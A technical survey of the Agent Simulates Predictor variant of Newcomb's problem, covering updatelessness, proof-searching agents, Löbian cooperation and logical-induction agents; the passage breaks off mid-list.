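In ASP, though, the boxes are closed and the agent receives the same input whatever the forecast was, so it has no observation to ignore. It gains the harmful knowledge earlier, while it is still ranking policies. If Dai's "mathematical intuition" subroutine is powerful enough to run the predictor, it returns the actual forecast with certainty for every policy. Moving from UDT1 to UDT1.1 doesn't help either, since there is only one possible observation.

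The agent has lost its logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts it already has. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long article on agents that are part of the world they reason about, introduces the idea with a video-game player called Alexei who can hold an entire game in his head. Alexei may have empirical uncertainty about which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given sequence of button presses would do in a given deterministic game, because he can work it out. Standard Bayesian probability assumes that every agent, like Alexei, gives probability 1 to whatever follows from what it knows, but real reasoners do not. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

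An agent can therefore be updateless about observations, ranking policies as if it had not yet seen anything. It can also be updateless about logical facts, ranking policies as if it had not yet worked out some of those facts.

A version of Counterfactual Mugging separates the two. It replaces the coin with the millionth decimal digit of pi, so that the agent is asked for $100 if the digit is odd and can win the $10,000 if it is even. *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls this kind of case Counterlogical Mugging. Before anyone calculates the digit, both possibilities seem equally likely, so paying is the better policy, as it was with the coin. If the digit is in fact odd and the agent can calculate it, ignoring its observations makes no difference, because it needs none to calculate a digit of pi. The agent pays only if it is also updateless about logic; otherwise it gives "even" a probability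 of zero, values paying at $0, and refuses.

It is harder to say what this second kind of updatelessness requires, because a coin that landed heads could have landed tails, but if the digit is odd, a world in which it is even was never consistent. Discussing this case on LessWrong, a commenter called lackofcheese argued that giving each possibility a prior probability of 50% makes it equivalent to the ordinary mugging. Slepnev, who thinks paying is probably right, asked how anyone knows that a different method of calculating the digit would give the same answer in the inconsistent world, "rather than blow up the calculator or something". lackofcheese suggested that an agent might search for a contradiction in a sealed-off part of its reasoning and pay only if it found one, collecting the $10,000 in one case and keeping its $100 in the other. Whether that would work depends on what an agent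 would find in an inconsistent world.

Updatelessness is also harder to implement for mathematics than for a coin toss. Before a coin toss, the agent can write down what to do after heads and after tails, then look up the answer later. But its later self will have proved mathematical facts that its earlier self could neither list nor understand, so the earlier self has to choose a program for a more capable successor to run, rather than a simple table. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* calls logical updatelessness one of the central open problems in decision theory, and groups it with other problems in which a limited agent tries to direct a more powerful one. *Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether an agent could ever fully achieve it. A partial version, from Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, has the agent choose its policy early in its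 reasoning, when it is still ignorant enough to believe that the forecast correlates with its choice.

### Is running the predictor the same as seeing into the box?

In the comments on Slepnev's *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (2014), lackofcheese argued that an agent that can calculate what box B holds might as well be able to see inside it. Slepnev's post represents decision problems as trees. Decision points that the player can't tell apart form an "information set", and the player chooses a plan for all the information sets at once. lackofcheese gave the ASP agent two information sets, one for each forecast the agent might calculate, which produces the same four policies as in Transparent Newcomb.

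The forecast is easy to determine for an agent that does the same thing in both information sets. lackofcheese did not specify the forecast for the other two policies. Let x be the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for the conformist, which always does what the forecast says, and let y be the same probability for the rebel, which always does the opposite.

| Policy | On calculating "one-box" | On calculating "two-box" | Chance that B is full | Expected payoff |
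|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | one-box | one-box | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Conformist | one-box | two-box | x | $1,000 + $999,000x |
| Two-boxer | two-box | two-box | 0 | $1,000 |
| Rebel | two-box | one-box | y | $1,001,000y |

The conformist can only equal the one-boxer, and does so when x = 1. The rebel does better than the one-boxer only if $1,001,000y > $1,000,000, which means y > 1000/1001, or about 99.9%. Otherwise one-boxing whatever the forecast is the best policy. lackofcheese guessed that the usual reading of ASP is x = y = 0, so that the conformist gets $1,000 and the rebel gets nothing. Drescher's filling rule for glass boxes would correspond to x = 1 and y = 0. A predictor that asked about an empty box would give x = 0 and y = 1, and the rebel would win, as it did with glass boxes. (All of this is for agents that don't randomise, since a predictor might treat randomisers in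 some special way.)

On this model, ASP is no harder than Transparent Newcomb. The agent should treat the forecast it calculates as if it had seen it, and choose its response beforehand. One reader of the original post had made a similar but blunter proposal, to one-box while fully expecting the box to be empty. This works if the predictor can tell that the agent would one-box even after calculating "two-box", because the predictor then forecasts one-boxing and the agent never calculates "two-box".

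Slepnev was not persuaded. He had already written in his post that this kind of tree can't capture ASP, because the problem is about logical uncertainty, and he replied that one should tackle that uncertainty directly instead of drawing diagrams that leave it unspecified. He seems right. In the table, the contents of box B vary with the policy, so an agent that accepts the table will one-box. But Drescher's agent has already run the predictor by the time it compares policies, so it would write the same contents in every row. lackofcheese agreed that such diagrams don't answer the underlying question without a theory of why one should draw them this way.

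The table also holds only if the predictor recognises a one-boxer. A predictor with unlimited power would, but this one has only a general idea of how the agent reasons. An agent that adopts the best policy in the table must still be simple enough, in the relevant respects, for the predictor to tell that it has.

The comparison with glass boxes led Slepnev to suggest restating ASP in the style of Drescher's transparent case, with a predictor that considers only how the agent would respond to a full box. This would settle what happens to an agent that does the opposite of the forecast, but the agent would still need a way to compare policies once it has calculated the forecast.

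### Is the case contradictory?

Some readers of the 2011 post thought the story contradicted itself, because the predictor seems both to respond to the agent's choice and not to respond to it. The predictor foresees the choice when Drescher works out what the predictor does, but when he works out what the agent does, the simulated predictor gives the same forecast whichever act the agent considers.

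But the events themselves are consistent, since the predictor forecasts two-boxing and the agent two-boxes. The predictor responds to the agent in the sense that it would have made a different forecast for a differently built agent. The forecast stays the same whether the agent supposes that it one-boxes or two-boxes, because the agent holds fixed whatever it has calculated when it makes suppositions. Drescher's case is an argument that this is a bad way to make suppositions, but that doesn't make the case impossible. There is also no infinite regress of each party simulating the other, because the predictor never runs the agent.

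A better complaint is that Drescher doesn't say what happens if the predictor can't reach any conclusion about the agent. One commenter thought this would happen when the agent simulates the predictor. Slepnev later agreed that the case was underspecified here and guessed that the predictor should leave box B empty. That default penalizes agents whose reasoning is hard to follow, since the predictor treats them like two-boxers even if they would one-box. Filling the box by default would instead reward an agent for being hard to predict and taking both boxes.

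### Supposing an act that won't happen

Step 3 has the same weakness that EDT had in front of a full glass box. If the agent has calculated that the forecast is "two-box" and is sure that the predictor is right, it can infer that it will two-box. One-boxing then has probability zero, so probabilities conditional on one-boxing are undefined. The forecast therefore doesn't keep its probability of 1 under every condition.

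The problem is worse for an agent that reasons by proof. According to Vladimir Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012), an agent that can infer its own decision can infer anything from the hypothesis that it decides otherwise, because anything follows from a falsehood. If it infers that it will two-box, it could "prove" that one-boxing leads to any payoff. *Embedded Agency* adds that a perfect Bayesian reasoner that knows its own source code should know its own action, and that more limited agents can run into the same difficulty.

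A common repair is for the agent to act at random on rare occasions, which keeps every act possible. This makes Drescher's argument work in ASP. Suppose the agent has calculated that the forecast is "two-box", but has a 1% chance of one-boxing at random. Box B is empty in those cases too, so one-boxing is worth $0 and two-boxing is worth $1,000. If the forecast is "one-box", one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000. The conditional probabilities are now well defined, and the agent still takes both boxes.

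The main question about step 3 is what the agent should hold fixed. FDT lets the forecast vary with the act, along with everything else that depends on the agent's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately leave open how an agent can imagine this. That omission does the most harm in cases like ASP, where the agent has to imagine a different result for a calculation it has just finished. It is also less clear in ASP that the forecast depends on the agent's function at all, since the predictor only reasons about that function and never runs it. *Embedded Agency* mentions the idea that an agent should treat exact copies of itself as fully under its control, with control dropping off sharply for looser models. In Drescher's story, though, the predictor forecasts correctly from a general description of the agent, which is a very loose model.

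Nesov instead tried to keep the agent from learning the forecast. He calls the weak predictor "defenseless" because it can't stop the agent from finding out the forecast, so he suggests that the agent protect it. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing only if it can prove that the agent will one-box. The agent resolves to two-box if it discovers a forecast of one-boxing during a short early period of reasoning. Since a proved forecast can't be wrong, the agent can never make that discovery during the period. It might still be able to show that *if* it one-boxes, then the predictor forecasts one-boxing, and act on this before it has simulated the predictor.

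Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world it should avoid predicting. Nesov replied that avoiding prediction might be a good idea for all sorts of facts, as long as the agent can still predict them conditionally on its own choice. He presented the proposal as tentative and left open the task of proving that the agent and the predictor would both do the right thing.

### Is it fair to judge an agent by its type?

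Someone who accepts every step of the argument might still object that the problem is unfair, rather than conclude that UDT is flawed. Yudkowsky and Soares defend Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how it decides. Chris Leong, in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, doubts that this defence covers ASP. The predictor can forecast the agent reliably only if the agent's algorithm is not too complex, so the algorithm matters as well as the decision. A simple program that always one-boxes gets $1,000,000, while a program that simulates the predictor and reasons for a long time before one-boxing might get nothing.

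Any fallible predictor sometimes pays two one-boxers differently, so this alone can't make a problem unfair. But in ASP, the errors would fall systematically on agents of a certain kind. Formal treatments of Newcomb's problem often rule this out. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), for example, grants that followers of one theory could be more "opaque" to a predictor than followers of another that recommends the same act, but then assumes that the predictor is equally likely to forecast two-boxing for both. ASP drops that assumption. Still, Drescher's predictor uses the agent's decision theory only as evidence about what the agent will do, and in his story the evidence is accurate.

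One commenter on the 2011 post wanted to exclude the case by definition. In this proposal, a decision theory takes a description of the world and a set of preferences and returns a strategy, and the world may respond only to the strategy. A problem is therefore ill-posed if its predictor examines the decision theory itself. The definition is tidy, but someone could still build such a predictor.

A reply to Leong proposed that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and that ASP does so because it is a simplified form of a difficulty in bargaining. Leong answered that real life can be unfair. He meant that a problem is "fair" if it belongs to some class of problems that a single algorithm could handle optimally. Another reply offered three roughly equivalent classes of this sort, including the one-player games in Slepnev's trees, and reported that ASP fits none of them.

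Another reply is to consider a long series of ASP problems in which the predictor and the agent both know what happened in all earlier rounds. If the agent keeps to a policy, the predictor eventually learns it from the record, whatever the agent's source code. Only the policy then matters, and the problem looks fair. This seems a good answer for agents that leave such a record. In a single round, the predictor can base its prediction only on the agent's type.

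The commenter who had raised bargaining also asked why anyone should want a definition of fairness that excludes ASP, since the problem doesn't look impossible to solve. If one decision theory does well on problems like ASP and another does well on everything else, a combined theory could identify the kind of problem it faces and use whichever theory suits that kind, so a theory that does well on both ought to exist. Leong's first intuition was the opposite, that doing well on ASP would mean doing badly elsewhere. The argument for a combined theory is attractive but incomplete. The predictor must be able to tell which of the two theories the agent will end up using. And if the agent identifies the problem by running the predictor, it knows the forecast before it has chosen how to respond.

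## Agent Simulates Predictor with agents that search for proofs

Drescher's argument depends on what the agent and the predictor can "deduce" about each other, but he doesn't define the term formally. Vladimir Slepnev formalized it by modeling both as programs that search for mathematical proofs. The agent in his model provably takes both boxes and finds box B empty. If the agent and the predictor swap reasoning abilities, the same kind of agent provably one-boxes and gets the million.

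### An agent that acts on proofs

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes the world as a program that calls the agent and returns a payoff. Nothing is random, and the agent can read its own source code and the world's. In ordinary Newcomb, the world program calls the agent once to decide what goes into box B and again to get the agent's actual choice, so the forecast is always right.

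The agent looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent does this, the payoff is that". It then takes the action with the highest payoff it has found. In ordinary Newcomb the proofs are short. Replacing both calls to the agent with "one-box" gives $1,000,000, and replacing them with "two-box" gives $1,000, so the agent one-boxes.

It is odd that this works. If an agent one-boxes, every statement of the form "if the agent two-boxes, then X" has a false premise and is therefore true, whatever X is. So "if the agent two-boxes, it gets $5 million" is true of this agent, and one might worry that the agent will prove it and act on it.

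Suppose it did find such a proof. Since $5 million is more than anything else on offer, the agent would two-box, and the premise would then be true. But the world program pays $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent's axioms would have proved a false statement. If the axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only true statements, no such proof exists. The agent can safely rely on the proved statement with the highest payoff because acting on that statement makes its premise true.

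A commenter on Slepnev's post extended the argument. If the agent could prove two different payoffs for the same act, it could derive a contradiction from supposing that act, and so prove that the act yields any sum, however large. It would then perform the act to get an enormous sum. So $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing are the only payoffs the agent can prove, as long as the length limit leaves room for these extra steps.

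The agent can't use this reasoning to prove that it will one-box, because the reasoning assumes that the agent's axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. If the agent could prove that it will one-box, two-boxing would be impossible and the earlier problem would return.

The agent in the theorems below looks for a proof that some act yields $1,001,000, then for a proof that some act yields $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It performs the first act for which it finds such a proof, and two-boxes if every search fails. This is a form of proof-based UDT, which evaluates each possible output of the agent's algorithm by what the agent can prove would follow from that output.

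### Two sets of axioms

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, covering addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Numbers can encode the successive states of a computer, so PA can also prove facts about programs. If a program finishes, PA can prove what it returns with a proof that follows the run one state at a time.

ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is much stronger than PA. It treats the natural numbers as a single completed set. ZFC proves that each axiom of PA is true of that set and that the rules of proof never lead from truths to a falsehood, so it proves that PA is sound. PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, because ZFC's consistency implies PA's own, which PA can't prove.

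In Slepnev's model, one party has stronger axioms but can only check proofs up to length N, while the other has weaker axioms but can search through every proof.

| | Agent Trusts Predictor | Agent Simulates Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches | ZFC proofs up to length N | all PA proofs |
| Predictor searches | all PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N |
| Stronger axioms | agent | predictor |
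| More computing power | predictor | agent |
| Agent's choice | one-box | two-box |
| Box B | full | empty |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In both columns, the predictor searches for a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that it two-boxes, and stops at the first it finds. It fills box B if it proves one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it proves two-boxing or finds no proof.

### The lemma

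Both results rest on one lemma. Let X be a program that returns either 1 or 2, and suppose ZFC has a short proof that X finishes within N steps. "Short" here means a length that grows roughly with the logarithm of N, which is about the number of digits in N. Then ZFC also has a short proof that:

X returns 1 if and only if PA proves that X returns 1.

One direction follows from soundness. ZFC proves that whatever PA proves is true, so if PA proves that X returns 1, then X returns 1. For the other direction, suppose that X returns 1. Since X finishes, PA can prove the result by tracing the whole run. That trace may be enormous, but ZFC only has to prove that it exists.

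(A commenter pointed out that the trace is longer than the original proof allowed for. Each of N states can take up to about N symbols to write down, so the obvious PA proof needs at least about N² symbols. This doesn't affect either theorem, because the party that searches in PA has no length limit.)

### Why the agent with stronger axioms one-boxes

Suppose the agent searches ZFC proofs up to length N and the predictor searches all PA proofs. For large enough N:

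1. The agent is certain to finish, because its search has a limit. It takes far more than N steps, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a short formula describes the bound, so ZFC can still prove it quickly.
2. By the lemma, ZFC has a short proof that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does. That is the condition under which the predictor fills box B.
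3. So ZFC proves, within the agent's limit, that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and that two-boxing yields $1,000.
4. The agent first looks for a proof that some act yields $1,001,000. If it found one it would perform that act, and ZFC would then prove both that the payoff is $1,001,000 and that it isn't. So there is no such proof if ZFC is consistent. For the same reason, the agent finds no proof that two-boxing yields $1,000,000.
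5. It does find a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, so it one-boxes.
6. Since the agent's run is finite, PA proves that it one-boxes. The predictor finds this proof and fills the box.

The agent gets the million without working out the forecast separately, because it can prove that the predictor is right. That proof is enough to connect the contents of the box to the agent's choice.

### Why the agent with more computing power two-boxes

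Now suppose the agent searches all PA proofs and the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length N. To learn that an unlimited search has failed, the agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that instantly determines whether any given program will ever stop. This time the predictor's search is the one certain to finish, so the lemma applies to the predictor.

1. Whatever the predictor does, PA proves that it does it, because PA can trace the predictor's finite run.
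2. If box B is full, PA proves that it is full, and therefore that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. The agent looks for that payoff first. It can't come across a proof that one-boxing yields $1,001,000 before this one, because it would then one-box and get only $1,000,000, and PA would have proved something false. So it two-boxes.
3. If box B is empty, PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,000. It can't prove that either act yields more, since the agent would perform that act and again make the proof false. Nor can it prove that one-boxing yields $1,000. So the agent two-boxes here as well.
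4. ZFC can prove all of this briefly, because it can prove PA sound. The predictor therefore finds a proof, within its limit, that the agent two-boxes, and it leaves box B empty.

So the agent two-boxes and gets $1,000, as in Drescher's story. The predictor can prove that the agent's search leads to two-boxing whatever is in the box, so it doesn't need to run the search, which it couldn't do even in principle.

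Jessica Taylor's idea removes the artificial length limit, on which the result might seem to depend, by giving both parties unlimited proof searches with halting oracles of different levels. The party with stronger axioms uses ZFC and an ordinary halting oracle. The other party uses PA together with every true statement of the form "every number n has this property", where a finite calculation can check the property for any given n. (One such statement is that PA is consistent, which means that no number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction.) To search for proofs from all these axioms, this party needs a second-level oracle, which can answer halting questions about programs that themselves use a halting oracle.

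The lemma carries over. ZFC proves that the enlarged arithmetic is sound. In the other direction, what a party with an ordinary halting oracle does depends only on whether certain searches ever succeed. If a search succeeds, arithmetic can check the proof it found, and if it never succeeds, that fact is one of the extra axioms. Both theorems then follow as before: an agent with the stronger axioms gets the million, and one with the stronger oracle gets $1,000. There is also a fully finite version in which both parties have limits but one limit is far higher. The failure persists in all these versions, so it is hard to blame on the length limit.

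### What the losing agent has proved

The losing agent can trace the predictor's run and prove that if it one-boxes, it gets $0. This is true because the box is empty and the agent won't one-box. But the box is empty only because the predictor could prove that the agent wouldn't one-box. The statement is useless as a guide to what one-boxing is worth, because if the predictor could prove that an agent one-boxes, that agent would find $1 million in the box.

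One could object that the agent may still be right to two-box, given what it can prove. PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent can't rule out that the predictor reasons from contradictory axioms and makes unreliable forecasts. The agent can establish what the forecast is but has no grounds for trusting it, so it would be sensible to take the extra $1,000.

The commenter who made this objection also replied to it. If one-boxing were an impossible act about which anything follows, one would expect PA to prove both that it yields $0 and that it yields $1,000,000, or to prove neither. PA proves only the first. I think the reply shows that something is wrong with the agent's method of comparing acts, although the objection does explain how an agent with sound axioms can end up using a bad method.

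Giving the agent the missing axiom doesn't solve the problem. A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post called the predictor's advantage unfair, but noted that if each party had an axiom stating that the other's system is consistent, both systems would be inconsistent. Each could use the other's consistency to prove its own, which no consistent system of this kind can do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If neither party can prove that the other's system is consistent, the predictor probably can't prove what the agent will do, and box B stays empty by default.

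### Spurious proofs and the diagonal method

A different kind of proof can mislead agents of this type even in ordinary Newcomb. Suppose an agent acts on the first payoff it proves for each act, and first proves that one-boxing yields $0 and that two-boxing yields $1,000. It then two-boxes, which makes the statement about one-boxing true, since the agent never one-boxes. A proof is spurious if it assigns a payoff to an act only because the agent won't perform it.

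A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* gave a simpler example. A world pays 1,000 for act 1 and 5 for act 2. Suppose something tells the agent that if it takes act 1 it gets 1, and if it takes act 2 it gets 5. The agent then takes act 2, and both statements are true, the first only because the agent doesn't take act 1. So an agent can choose badly even when the if-then statements it relies on are true.

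Nesov's diagonal method is a defence against spurious proofs. It adapts the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. If such a program existed, one could write a second program that runs the first on its own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts. Similarly, an agent that can simulate a predictor can make itself unpredictable by committing to do the opposite of whatever the predictor predicts.

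Nesov's agent uses a halting oracle to check, for each act, whether its axioms prove that it won't perform that act. If they do, it performs the act immediately. Sound axioms can't prove a statement that the agent would then make false, so the agent never has to act on this rule. But the rule prevents the agent from proving that any act is impossible, so it can't derive spurious payoffs from such a proof.

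Without an oracle, the agent applies the rule only to proofs up to a certain length. Suppose the correct proof about one-boxing has length at most L, and a spurious proof that one-boxing yields $0 also has length at most L. Combining them gives a proof, only slightly longer than 2L, that the agent doesn't one-box. If the agent checks all proofs up to that length, it will find this one and one-box, making the proof's conclusion false. Sound axioms can't prove a false statement, so there is no spurious proof of length L or less.

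One drawback is that the agent has to know L beforehand. *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) avoids this with an agent that takes the first set of payoffs it can prove, then uses the diagonal method to guard against rival sets with somewhat longer proofs. When a reader asked why this protection needs to extend much beyond the length L of the first proof, the answer was that otherwise a rival proof of length L + 10 might exist, and it would be hard to say why the slightly shorter proof deserved more trust.

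The diagonal rule protects the agent in ordinary Newcomb, but it wouldn't help the losing agent in Agent Simulates Predictor. That agent proves that one-boxing yields $0 by tracing the predictor. It never proves that it won't one-box, so the rule would never fire.

To protect a weak predictor, Nesov proposed applying the same method to the forecast. The agent two-boxes if it discovers early in its reasoning that the predictor forecast one-boxing. Slepnev asked whether the predictor wouldn't then forecast two-boxing. Nesov answered that the rule is meant to stop the agent from discovering the forecast during that early period, and doesn't stop the predictor from making it. A weak predictor also has a better chance of following the agent's reasoning if the agent decides within that period.

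Even if this keeps the forecast hidden, the agent may run out of time before it proves that one-boxing means a full box, and the predictor may be unable to prove that the agent one-boxes.

### Proofs that take their own length into account

If an agent loses the million by thinking for too long, perhaps it should be able to notice that. A reader of the 2011 post asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any proof longer than some limit earns it only $1,000. One answer was that existing agents could prove this but couldn't respond to it. The harm comes from using the long proof, so an agent could in principle find one and ignore it, but nobody had written a rule to make it do so. The reader suggested letting proofs use their own length as a premise, so that the agent would choose a shorter proof with a better payoff. Slepnev said he would like a theory that did this automatically,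 but that his formalisation didn't.

An easier case, the limited predictor problem, has a partial answer. In this problem, the predictor runs the agent's code for N steps and assumes that the agent will two-box if it hasn't finished by then. The agent therefore has to find the right answer within N steps.

An agent with a halting oracle can do this once N is reasonably large, because the oracle answers instantly and the agent's own run is short. Agents without oracles run into trouble if N is algorithmically random, meaning that no description of it is much shorter than its digits. If N has 1,000 binary digits, the predictor's source code must be at least about 1,000 bits long, and so must any proof that quotes it. Searching through all proofs of that length takes on the order of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which is about as large as N itself. By the time the agent finds a proof it can use, the predictor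 has stopped simulating the agent.

If N is huge but has a short definition, an agent can succeed by tracking its own running time. It looks for proofs about what it will get if it performs a given act and finishes within a given number of steps. Let L be the length of the proof that the predictor forecasts the agent correctly, and let g(L) be the bound on the agent's time to find and defend that proof. The agent one-boxes successfully whenever N is larger than g(L). In the version worked out for this problem, g grows doubly exponentially, so N has to be something like a triple exponential.

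This shows that an agent can treat its running time as part of its choice, along with its act. But the predictor in this problem runs the agent until time is up, so it can easily predict any agent that answers quickly enough. Drescher's predictor reasons about an agent in general terms and may predict one that it could never run to the end. An agent that answers quickly enough for the time-limited predictor may still be too complex for Drescher's to predict.

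### Searching for proofs on one side only

Another fix is to change what the parties try to prove. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues study programs that read each other's source code before playing a single prisoner's dilemma, which they call analogous to Newcomb's problem. If each program tried to simulate the other, neither would ever finish. Their program FairBot instead looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

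Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also looks consistent. This follows from Löb's theorem, which states that if PA proves "if PA proves S, then S", then PA proves S. Each FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the other does, so PA proves that if PA proves mutual cooperation, then both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves mutual cooperation, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

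The same argument works with boxes. Let the predictor fill box B if and only if it can prove that the agent one-boxes, and let the agent one-box if and only if it can prove that box B is full. Write One for "the agent one-boxes", Full for "box B is full" and □ for "PA proves that". Then:

1. PA proves □One → Full, from the predictor's code.
2. PA proves □Full → One, from the agent's code.
3. So PA proves □(One and Full) → (One and Full).
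4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves (One and Full).

The agent one-boxes in front of a full box and gets the million. LaVictoire and colleagues note that versions with limits on proof length also work if the limits are large enough, and that two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different axioms, provided that the two systems share a suitable core. So an imbalance of axioms or computing power need not prevent a good outcome. If this agent works out the forecast by brute force and finds the box full, it has found another proof that the box is full, so it still one-boxes.

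Changing the predictor alone isn't enough. One reader proposed a predictor that searches only for proofs of one-boxing, and Slepnev replied that a UDT agent would still two-box. For example, the losing agent above would trace this predictor too. If it found the box full, it would prove that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and would therefore two-box. So the agent also has to stop looking for such proofs.

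FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone. Similarly, the corresponding agent in Newcomb's problem would leave $1,000 behind when facing a predictor that fills box B for everyone. LaVictoire and colleagues address this with a program called PrudentBot. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and, using slightly stronger axioms, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The corresponding agent in Newcomb's problem would one-box only if it could also prove that the predictor leaves box B empty for an agent that always two-boxes.

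That further proof needs the stronger axioms because it has to show that the predictor finds no proof that an agent that always two-boxes will one-box. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that this agent one-boxes, so the proof needs the added axiom that PA is consistent.

These programs show that a powerful agent and a weak predictor can reach the good outcome in a single game, without earlier games or identical code. But their designers knew what kind of game the programs would play and chose which proofs they would look for accordingly. UDT was supposed to derive the right act from a description of the world, so it would have to discover that it should look for proofs that the box is full and ignore proofs that two-boxing pays more.

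### Mennen's approach

Alex Mennen's approach to ASP replaces proofs of exact payoffs with expected payoffs. The agent uses a logical uncertainty engine, a subroutine that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't proved or refuted, and chooses its action early enough for the predictor to follow its reasoning. It can treat the predictor's axioms as probably consistent without proving that they are. Mennen described the algorithm as a minimal solution that behaves correctly for good reasons and didn't claim it was fully general.

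A reader asked whether the agent would one-box against a predictor with stronger axioms, even if it thought those axioms were probably consistent. Mennen had no proof that it would, and he decided the problem was more serious than he had first thought. The agent compares its acts by conditional expected payoff, so it has to consider what two-boxing would imply. Suppose it is confident that it will one-box and that a consistent predictor will foresee this. Two-boxing would then imply either that the agent had made a mistake or that the predictor's axioms were inconsistent. If the predictor is built to fill the box when its axioms are inconsistent, the agent might expect the box to be full if it two-boxes.

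Let p be the probability, given that the agent two-boxes, that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent and the box is full. By the agent's estimate, two-boxing has an expected value of $1,000 + $1,000,000p, and one-boxing has an expected value of at most $1,000,000. Two-boxing therefore looks better once p exceeds 99.9%. So an agent may decide to two-box if it considers a flaw in the predictor's axioms more than about a thousand times as likely as a blunder of its own.

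The agent is safe if it keeps enough doubt about itself, but Mennen thought this would have terrible consequences when the agent makes a series of decisions, because a plan is worth little to an agent that doesn't expect to carry it out. He would have preferred to replace conditional expectation with a better way of supposing that the agent acts differently, but said he had no coherent account of one.

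The agent can't just decide early and stop if it needs to simulate the predictor for some other reason, for example if the problem also requires it to report the simulation's result. Mennen suggested that the agent could divide its output into parts, choose its boxes quickly, and leave the simulation to a separate subroutine that is easier to reason about. This would require further changes to the algorithm, including a rule for deciding which divisions to consider and how much computing power to give each part. He said he had no good answer for a variant in which the simulation's result serves as a key.

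## Agent Simulates Predictor with logical induction

Mennen's agent relied on a subroutine that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it can't yet prove. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a general algorithm of this kind, which makes it possible to restate ASP for agents that estimate payoffs instead of proving them. In 2017 Abram Demski used the algorithm to design an agent that one-boxes.

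### A market in mathematical statements

Ordinary probability theory describes an ideal reasoner that is as sure of the 87,653rd digit of pi as of 1 + 1 = 2, no matter how long the digit takes to calculate.

A logical inductor replaces this ideal with a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the inductor's probability for the statement. A slow theorem-prover runs alongside the market and publishes one theorem after another. The traders are programs that run reasonably fast (in polynomial time). Roughly speaking, a market is a logical inductor if no such trader could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

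This requirement forces the prices to improve, because a trader can keep making money from any error that a fast program can detect until the prices change. The prices come to reflect patterns long before the theorem-prover confirms them. If a program only ever returns numbers in a certain range, for example, the prices will come to reflect that range even for runs that nobody has finished. If late digits of pi are too hard to predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" will settle at about 10 cents.

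Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm can meet the requirement, but they call it impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently, it isn't a decision-making algorithm, and its guarantees mostly concern the long run, so its early prices may be unreasonable.

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* restates ASP as a numbered series of problems. In problem n, the agent can run the market to stage n, but the predictor can run it only to an earlier stage, g(n), so the agent can work out exactly what the predictor will do. In the version with proofs, the agent had more computing power and the predictor had stronger axioms. Here the two differ only in how long they can run the market, because an inductor that runs long enough learns to trust the results of stronger axioms. The predictor may be wrong about individual problems, but if the agent settles on one act, the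 predictor eventually forecasts that act every time.

### Acting on the latest prices

The most obvious agent runs the market to stage n, calculates the expected payoff given each act, and picks the act for which it is higher. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant 2017) shows that this can fail even when the choice is between $5 and $10. Suppose a trader that owns most of the market's wealth bets that taking the $10 would turn out badly, and the bet is void unless the agent takes the $10. The agent sees the low price and takes the $5, so the trader loses no money and can repeat the bet next time.

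The usual remedy is for the agent to explore by performing each act on rare occasions that it can't predict. Bets about unusual acts then sometimes pay out, and the agent learns to take the $10.

But exploration leads the agent to two-box in ASP. Suppose it two-boxes in a random 1% of problems and one-boxes in the rest. The predictor can't tell which problems those will be, so it fills box B in all of them. Two-boxing then pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. The market learns from this record that two-boxing pays $1,000 more, and the agent starts to two-box regularly. The predictor comes to expect this and leaves box B empty, but two-boxing still pays $1,000 more. According to *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018), the agent ends up with $1,000 each time.

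Garrabrant gets the same result when the predictor uses exactly the same prices as the agent, so the agent can fail even without more computing power than the predictor. *Embedded Agency* explains the error with the example of a job interview for a security guard, where the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might not foresee a single random theft, which could then be profitable, but would reject an applicant who habitually steals. By exploring, the agent learns the value of a random theft and mistakes it for the value of habitual stealing.

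### Choosing a policy from earlier prices

Demski's agent uses the market at a very early stage, f(n), to choose a policy, and again at stage n to apply it. The function f could be the logarithm, for example. The policy is a program that takes the whole list of stage-n prices and returns an act.

1. The agent runs the market to stage m = f(n).
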